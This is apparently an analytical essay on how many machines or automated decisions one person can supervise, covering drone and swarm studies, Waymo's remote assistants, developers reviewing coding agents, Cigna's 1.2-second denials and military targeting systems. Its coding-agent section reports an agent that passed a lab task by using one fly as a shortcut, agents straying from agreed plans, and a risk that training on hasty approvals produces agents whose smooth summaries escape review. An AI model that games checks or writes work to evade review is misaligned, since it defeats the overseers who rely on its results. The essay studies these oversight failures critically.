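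Under the 70% rule, the warehouse operator should supervise three robots. Each takes a fifth of her time, so three keep her busy 60% of the time and four would keep her busy 80%. The textbook queueing model in the first section shows the same pattern. The 70% figure comes from people making fast decisions at a screen, so there is no reason to expect it to hold exactly for a product manager reading legal reviews. But anyone whose work arrives irregularly needs some spare capacity.

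Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the missile study with other simulator experiments. One person could handle a single drone when only the basic flying was automated, four or five vehicles when software did some of the navigation and proposed actions for approval, and eight to twelve when the vehicles did all their own navigation. Cummings and colleagues note that most of these studies relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator's performance was acceptable, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

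Some of the increase may also have come from operators checking less. In one of the reviewed experiments, people had got into the habit of accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right, and some of their approvals had become a formality. With more automation, they attacked more things that were not targets. The system's designers settled on four drones per operator.

Given these numbers, it is surprising that *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The evidence comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns on military bases. In the final exercise, in November 2021, two trained commanders from the team took turns running the swarm alone from a virtual reality headset, without seeing it directly.

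The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, rather than steering the robots. A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, turned the tactic into instructions, and for some tactics kept the robots out of each other's way. The robots found their own routes, and drones with low batteries swapped out automatically. The team had also prepared mission plans in advance and could test them in a simulator. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

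The researchers estimated the commanders' workload continuously from measurements of mental, physical, speech and listening effort and a model of visual effort. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% counted as overload. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

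Both results can be true because a person's limit applies to the number of separate decisions she has to make, not necessarily the number of machines. Each missile could need its own targeting decision. The robots came in groups that shared a tactic, and in one mission that Adams and colleagues illustrate, the swarm appears to the commander as six groups, which is well within the range of the simulator experiments.

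Many of the robots, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, were also interchangeable. When one broke down, another could often take over, so a commander could ignore most individual failures. The group therefore had a much longer neglect time than any single robot. This redundancy works for surveying a building, but it wouldn't help the manager with the bicycle light, who has only one legal review and needs it to be right.

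Cummings and Guerlain measured how well people performed as the number of missiles rose, whereas the swarm study's workload figures describe how hard two experts were working. People can have a comfortable workload and still miss a lot, as the drone operators did when they sat idle while there was a problem. The swarm's completed missions are better evidence of performance, though they came from the team that built the system.

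The swarm experiment does show that software can take over part of the integration without removing the person. The dispatcher divided much of the work and resolved the kinds of conflict a program can check for, such as two drones about to occupy the same space. The commander still decided the swarm's purpose at each moment.

### Driverless cars

Commercial robotaxis are now the largest example of one person looking after many vehicles. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported that as of 17 February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars per assistant. Each week, the cars were driving more than four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides.

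Not all the cars are on the road at once. If they average 15 miles an hour, covering four million miles a week takes about 1,600 cars moving at any moment, or about 23 per assistant. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week. That allows at most 1.8 minutes of attention per ride, or about 1.2 minutes if the assistants are busy 70% of the time.

These ratios are far higher than those in the experiments because Waymo's assistants do a narrower job. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that they don't drive the cars remotely, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In rare cases, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Assistants give advice when the car meets something it can't resolve.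 Because the car passes these decisions up to a person, which is called escalation, nobody has to watch it the rest of the time.

People can supervise far fewer vehicles when they have to watch them continuously. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a 2025 study, 24 people each monitored between three and nine simulated driverless cars in a model of Coventry. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. The study puts the best range at five to seven cars, with short surges to nine possible. People watching only three did worse than those watching five, because they tended to micromanage, misjudged which cars needed help and handed over control unnecessarily. So a very light load isn't the safest, at least when the job is only watching.

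The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones when she only had to monitor the aircraft's health. Finding out how many she could direct on a mission required a separate study.

With escalation, the operator doesn't have to watch for trouble because the car detects it and requests help. This addresses the largest delay in the drone experiment, but only for problems the car detects. If a car makes an error with high confidence, it won't request help. The staffing ratio also depends on cars running into trouble at different times. If a power cut disabled every traffic light in a city, hundreds of cars could request help at once, and the average time per ride would then be a poor guide to how long each car waits.

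Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant doesn't show how often the cars ask for help, how long they wait or how good the answers are, so an outsider can't tell whether the assistants' workload is comfortable or stretched. On 3 February, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies with 14 questions, including how often humans intervene and how long the delay is on the connection between car and assistant (Senator Markey's office, 2026). At the end of March, his office published a report that accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and described safety practices that varied widely between companies. Markey also asked federal regulators to investigate, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes the concern that some of the assistants work overseas.

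### When the tasks affect one another

Crandall and Cummings (2007), using the same kind of model, explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks, as taxis on different streets generally do. But an integrator's tasks are usually connected, so each time she returns to one, she also has to check it against the others.

A small change to the formula shows how much this costs. Suppose that each time the warehouse operator returns to a robot, she needs the usual 3 minutes plus 1 minute for each other robot whose work might conflict with it. With n robots the interaction time is 3 + (n − 1) minutes, and the fan-out is the n that solves

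n = NT / (3 + (n − 1)) + 1

With a neglect time of 12 minutes, an operator can run about 3.3 connected robots, compared with 5 independent ones. Doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes raises these numbers to 4.6 and 9. When neglect times are long, the number of connected robots she can run grows roughly with the square root of the neglect time, so quadrupling the neglect time only about doubles that number.

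In a drone experiment reported in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three drones fairly well but had more trouble with more than six. The researchers attributed this mainly to interactions between drones, which increased much faster than routine monitoring. Their remedy was to group the drones into teams and let the operator manage the teams, much as in the swarm. Grouping works if most conflicts occur within a group, where software can settle them. The conflict between the waterproof claim and the winter deadline involves design, law, pricing and advertising, so the manager would still have to settle it however those services were grouped.

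The services also differ from one another more than the robots did. Olsen and Goodrich expected a mix of different robots to be harder to supervise, because at each switch the operator has to recall both the situation and what that robot can do. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suspected that variety may limit supervision more than number does.

Longer unattended runs raise a further difficulty. When a robot gets stuck, the operator mostly needs to know where it is now, and it hardly matters whether it has been driving for ten minutes or two hours. An AI service or agent that has worked alone for two hours has made choices all the way through, and the person who answers for the result has to understand at least the important ones. So interaction time grows with neglect time. Suppose each return takes 3 minutes plus a tenth of the length of the run. Then the fan-out is

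NT / (3 + 0.1 × NT) + 1

which never exceeds 11, however long the machine can work alone. In general, if understanding an hour of machine work takes a share k of an hour, the ceiling is 1/k + 1.

| Neglect time | Independent tasks | One extra minute per other task | Understanding takes a tenth of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 24 minutes | 9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 48 minutes | 17 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
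| 8 hours | 161 | 21.5 | 10.4 |

The figures for the extra minute and the tenth are invented, and no experiment in this line of research measured them. But they show why one person can't direct 161 machines that can each work alone for a whole day, unless she can accept their results without reviewing how the machines reached them. Sometimes she can, for example when a short test settles whether a result is right. Otherwise she can ask for a summary, which lowers k, but the summary may leave out a choice she would have made differently.

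## Software developers reviewing the work of coding agents

Software developers already supervise coding agents that can work alone for an hour and leave a lot to understand afterwards. A developer gives an agent a task, the agent edits the program, and the developer decides whether to keep the result. Colleagues then usually review it as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before someone merges it into the main version of the software. Review can therefore become less thorough at two points, when the developer checks the agent's work and when colleagues check the pull request.

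### What developers check instead of the code

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality rules made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The developers were describing their own habits, and probably made them sound a little tidier than they are.

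The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into writing standing instructions, agreeing a plan with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces before it started, and into reviewing the result afterwards. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code. Whenever the agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

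The developers found substitutes for reading the code. Many judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. Others skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Some just trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well, where even reading every line doesn't help much if the reader can't recognise a fault. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

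Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", because agents will always be too fast and complex for people to examine everything they do. Two of the researchers first disagreed about whether the habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and they settled it by going back to the developers' reasons. Their conclusion is convincing about motives, but a well-meant shortcut can let through as many faults as a lazy one, and the interviews couldn't measure how many got through.

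"Necessary" also seems too strong for people who decide how much work to hand out. One of the 17 developers read and approved every line, because colleagues who make integration decisions rely on that developer knowing exactly how the code works. This developer was taking responsibility for the whole, which is part of integration. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, which is also sensible, because a fault there would do little harm.

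A plan is weak evidence about code, and the developers described agents that strayed from the task, or made an important technical decision and forgot it hours later. Tests are better evidence because they run the code, but they only check what somebody thought to specify.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed the averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With other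 flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong result.

### Approving almost everything

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked all users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. That month, Anthropic replaced most of the requests with an automated check by default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

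A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, since most commands are harmless. If 3% of commands were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97% without making a mistake. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they hadn't stopped paying attention altogether. Plans come up much less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. Users probably rejected some of the plans because they wanted a change, not because they had found a fault.

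For an experiment, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

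Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused sound commands, which is also needed to tell how close this comes to nominal approval. The 3% refusal rate in ordinary use is a rough substitute. Early in a session, testers refused dangerous commands nearly six times as often as users refuse commands in general, but after 50 requests, they refused them less than twice as often. By that point, an approval was very weak evidence that the command was safe.

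The experiment has two weaknesses. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users do. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to justify making the automated check the default. But the gap is large, with the check blocking 800 commands that a person had approved and people blocking only 6 that the check had let through.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less reliably. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People may choose different modes for different work, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

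By June 2026, many users had stopped approving individual commands. About 48% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let Claude Code run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Developers can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows users moving towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does before it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight, and that the interruptions suggest active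 monitoring. The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise from 5% to 9% could occur without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she has less need to interrupt it. An agent that doesn't wait for approval probably also does more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt.

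Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted into categories, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

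Even so, giving up the approvals is probably worthwhile for most single commands. The approvals caught few dangerous commands in the experiment, and they used up attention that developers could spend on the plan. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches, which is the kind of decision an integrator should make. As with Waymo's cars, though, escalation only covers the problems that the machine detects, and the agent that used one fly as a stand-in for all of them didn't ask anyone.

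Developers appear to supervise coding agents less closely during long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined records from Claude Code with data on the resulting code, and sorted turns by how much of the time a person was active. People were active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of ordinary short turns. Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, roughly 11 times as many as long turns with close supervision.

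Some of that difference reflects the type of task, and some of the long runs were mostly spent waiting for automated tests to finish. Jellyfish also can't tell whether a person is interrupting or adding information. But a developer who comes back to 11,800 new lines can no longer intervene in the choices that produced them. Experienced users may well aim their oversight better on short tasks, but on the longest runs most of it has to happen at the end, when there is the most to read.

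### What more code did to the queue

When developers work faster with agents, their colleagues receive more pull requests. In 2025, Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, reported on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. With AI coding assistants, developers merged 98% more pull requests, and reviews took 91% longer.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which it used AI least with the two in which it used AI most:

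| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests a developer deals with per day | +67.4% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |

Developers now deal with 67% more pull requests a day, and each is 51% larger. Multiplying the two gives roughly two and a half times as many changed lines per person. Merged pull requests rose by only 16%, far less than in Faros's 2025 data, and Faros thinks review was holding them back. It warns that the two reports shouldn't be read as a trend because they cover different companies.

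Faros measures time in review with software that tracks which stage a task is in, so the figure includes hours when nobody is working on the pull request. Faros doesn't give the starting share of unreviewed merges, so a rise of 31.3% could mean going from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%. It left out measures without a statistically significant link to AI use, so measures that stayed flat are missing. It also compares different periods, so its results include the effects of anything else that changed in those two years.

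*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single mid-sized software company. The researchers had access to the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, and no employee of the company took part in the analysis. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

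Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests, and the new ones were larger. A reviewer whose attention load from reviewing was 0.6 before the increase would have reached 1.2 if they had reviewed each pull request with the same care. To keep up, reviewers had to take hours from other tasks or spend less time on each review. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

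A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The rate at which the firm undid merged changes or had to fix them afterwards stayed flat, so there is no sign in these figures that thinner human review did any harm. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the agents' code may have been good enough that human review had less to find. Faults in a larger and less familiar program may also take longer to surface than the study lasted. Because there were twice as many pull requests, a flat rate still means about twice as many undone or fixed changes in total.

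Faros, by contrast, reports worse quality, with more than three times as many incidents (failures in live software) per pull request and 54% more bugs per developer. I would put more weight on He and colleagues' findings for the firm they studied, since they had its full records and weren't selling anything. But that firm was an unusually favourable place for AI, because it welcomed the tools and put no limit on their use.

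### Complacency and lost skill

One reason developers check coding agents' work less is automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less as one comes to rely on it. In a 2010 review of earlier experiments, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it appears in both experts and beginners when other tasks compete with the checking for their attention. A developer who has several agents to check and a queue of colleagues' pull requests to review faces that competition all day.

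Passi and Singh argue that an agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. If one change in five is faulty, a reviewer who reads ten will probably find a fault, which gives her a reason to keep reading, but if one in 200 is faulty, she may read carefully for weeks and find nothing. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which are too short for reviewers to lose a skill, so fatigue or complacency must explain it.

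Skill loss happens more slowly. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails and they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The developers in the interviews described an early form of this skill loss. One spent quite a while working out how an agent's code fitted together in order to make a small change, such as a font size.

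The same paper, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes how both problems could feed back into the agents. A tired reviewer approves work because its summary reads smoothly. If developers of AI systems treat the approval as a sign of success and train on it, the next version will write smoother summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

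Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. The reply is fair, but Anthropic's data on interruptions suggest that users adapt somewhat. The argument that skills decay also rests mostly on research into other uses of AI and older kinds of automation. Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the fieldwork report and this paper, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be.

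### Running fewer agents

The simplest remedy is to start less work. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that a developer should run only as many agents as she can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". When a fast program feeds a slow one, software engineers likewise make the fast one wait so that the queue doesn't grow without end.

Osmani offers no measurements, but the fan-out formula gives a similar answer under reasonable assumptions. If an agent works for 40 minutes and its work takes 15 minutes to review, one person can keep about 3.7 agents busy (40 / 15 + 1). In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually has three or four sessions open at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, though, he goes back to checking each comment himself.

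Osmani also advises developers to send isolated tasks to background agents but handle hard problems, such as a strange bug or a design question, one at a time. Osmani recommends reviewing several results in one sitting, because developers who return to each one separately have to rebuild the context every time, and having agents use a test or a screenshot to show that the routine parts work. When reviews are batched, however, mistakes in finished work can spread into whatever the agents build on top of it before anyone looks.

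A developer can limit how much work her own agents produce, but not how much her colleagues' agents produce. Like Naito's patent office, a reviewer at the firm that He and colleagues studied had no say over how much arrived. Limiting the work to what reviewers can handle would therefore need a decision by the whole team. At that firm, which measured success by the number of merged pull requests, it would also have meant giving up the target.

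### Automating some of the review

Firms can also automate part of the checking. Anthropic's automated check replaces most permission requests, but goes back to asking a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It looks for dangerous actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, and doesn't assess the quality of the code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

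The check also makes more work for the people who review pull requests. Anthropic reports that users in business teams who switched to it ship about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers had an attention load of 0.8, that increase alone would raise the load to 1.

Review agents read a pull request and list possible bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on pull requests with known bugs. The best agent's top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had already got past whatever review took place. However, even the best model ran code in only about a tenth of its turns, and some agents believed misleading descriptions of what a change did, much as developers tend to trust a coding agent's plan.

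The agents did much worse without a specific change to look at. *PROBE* (2026) tested them on auditing whole codebases for bugs that the maintainers had later fixed. A simple prompt recovered fewer than 1% of these bugs, and the best of the more elaborate set-ups, across ten models, recovered 20.8%. Most of the bugs the agents reported were real but differed from those the maintainers had fixed, with more small local errors such as wrong arithmetic, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Review agents therefore seem ready to take over a good part of checking individual changes, but judging the program as a whole still falls largely to people.

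Faros recommends assigning reviewers by risk. People would review security-sensitive code and anything customers depend on, agents could review the rest, and no change would be merged without review. Faros also recommends limiting the size of pull requests and giving the agents that write them better instructions and tests, arguing that adding reviewers only treats the symptom. These proposals are sensible, but Faros doesn't show that firms that adopted them did better.

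### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to support the people who still review. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do some of the work without AI. An employer could also plant known errors and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. They concede that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees, and that early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate fell steeply within sessions, which is a good reason to try breaks, but Anthropic reports no test of whether a break brings the rate back up.

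Passi and Singh instead want systems to show reviewers a few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. In one example they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Hardly anyone would read all of that to check the answer.

The biology lab had such a cue for another task, in which an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, a biologist can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. The plot doesn't reveal every error, though. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data between them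 shifts every label by one video frame, but the plot still looks plausible.

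## Insurance claims and military targets approved in seconds

Software developers can mostly decide for themselves how closely to read an agent's work. A doctor who denies an insurance claim or an officer who approves an air strike has less choice, because law or military procedure requires a human decision and a bad one harms people outside the institution. Even so, some people approve decisions with little or no review. The best evidence is from the US health insurer Cigna, whose internal records include the number of decisions and the seconds spent on them.

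### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report relied on company documents and interviews with former staff. The system behind the denials, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list that pairs certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers them necessary. After a patient's treatment, software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the bill with this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

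Cigna and ProPublica both describe PxDx as software that checks codes against a fixed list. ProPublica calls it an "algorithm". Cigna (2025) denied this in court, and Cigna's public reply says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it learns nothing. So the doctors weren't deferring to a persuasive AI system, and the speed of their approvals needs another explanation.

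The reviews were so fast partly because doctors handled claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to Cigna, as reported in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, each mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time. The two accounts agree on the size of the batch. At the average of 1.2 seconds a claim, a doctor would take a minute to get through 50 patients' claims, which is slower than the doctor ProPublica quoted.

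According to Cigna's spreadsheet, one medical director signed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the total covers the same two months, these three doctors signed roughly seven-eighths of the denials. Each month the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

State laws required Cigna's doctors to do more than sign denials. California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The state's insurance rules also call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible, and its regulators told ProPublica that a medical director who simply rubber-stamped the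 software's output would have difficulty complying. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the program said that some executives thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it.

Cigna's defence is partly persuasive. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process. The denials, it says, make up less than 1% of its total claims. If the 94% also held in early 2022, 300,000 denials imply about 5 million claims, most of them paid without anyone looking at them. The review comes after treatment, so nobody loses care, and the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code. Cigna adds that patients who used a doctor in its network generally shouldn't receive a bill, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans.

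### What 1.2 seconds saved

The total time at the reported average is

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, which is little time when they have to open a patient's file, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor working 40 hours a week has about 320 hours in two months. Cigna would therefore have needed about 78 doctors working full time, whereas the batches took less than a third of one doctor's time.

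Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse screening it before a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the list typically cost about as much, so Cigna used to pay for many of them without reviewing the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, which is too little to justify a review costing hundreds of dollars but enough to make each denial worthwhile for Cigna if signing it costs almost nothing.

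Even so, Cigna could have chosen something between a full review and a click. At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, and the 25,000 hours would have cost about $3.75 million. If the nerve test's $135 is typical, Cigna could have paid for a short review of every claim and kept most of the savings. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that designed the system, called manual review of each rejection an "administrative hassle" that would mean hiring many more medical directors. He said the system had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars.

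Nobody tested whether these approvals were nominal by planting faulty denials among the sound ones, but at 1.2 seconds it is hard to see how they could have been anything else. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2 seconds inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. They write that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial.

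But the software had already compared most of those facts. A doctor who compares them again will nearly always get the same answer, whether she takes a second or an hour. She could catch a fault in the software, but she couldn't learn that this patient had a good reason for the test, because that information is in a file she hasn't opened. A reviewer therefore needs information the software didn't have, as well as time to use it.

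Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for the patient in ProPublica's report, a physician named Nick van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

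Appeals like his are a poor check on the system because so few people make them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If a third of the 300,000 denials had been wrong, and people had appealed right and wrong ones equally often, they would have appealed only 5,000 of the 100,000 mistakes. A high success rate among appeals is still a warning sign. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna in May 2023 that the success rate of PxDx appeals suggested policyholders were paying for care their plans should have covered.

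### The Cigna cases in court

Customers sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In March 2025, the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* threw out the claim for unpaid benefits. The court also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that there were no PxDx letters for those claims, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

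The court let the other plaintiffs proceed with the part of the case about human review. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In the court's summary, Cigna read this as allowing software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans. On the California statute, it reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. At this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it ruled that such a practice would be unlawful without deciding whether Cigna's doctors followed it.

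The case has moved slowly since then. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its lawyers share witnesses and document searches with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar suit filed in Connecticut in November 2023. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that one more plaintiff left in August 2026. Two remain, and only Samantha Dababneh still has a claim under California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed the same month, the parties agreed that the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of customers and that arguments would run into 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so more than four years will probably pass between the first complaint and any finding on how long the doctors looked at claims.

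### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. The officers described an AI system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and reviewed dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

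At 20 seconds each, approving all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one officer. The only error the check could detect was a woman marked by mistake. The officers said the system also marked men who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone, and in those cases the approval was nominal.

According to the officers, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred cases early in the war, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then authorised its use on a large scale. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. Someone senior had accepted this error rate before any officer approved a name, and that decision settled most of the individual cases. Similarly, the people who wrote Cigna's list settled the denials that its medical directors signed.

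The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine each target against the relevant legal definitions. The testimony is anonymous, and outsiders can't check it. But part of the denial concerns what analysts are required to do, and officers under pressure may not follow even sound rules.

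### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, does more of the integrator's work than Lavender did. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it and with which weapons, for a human to approve. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

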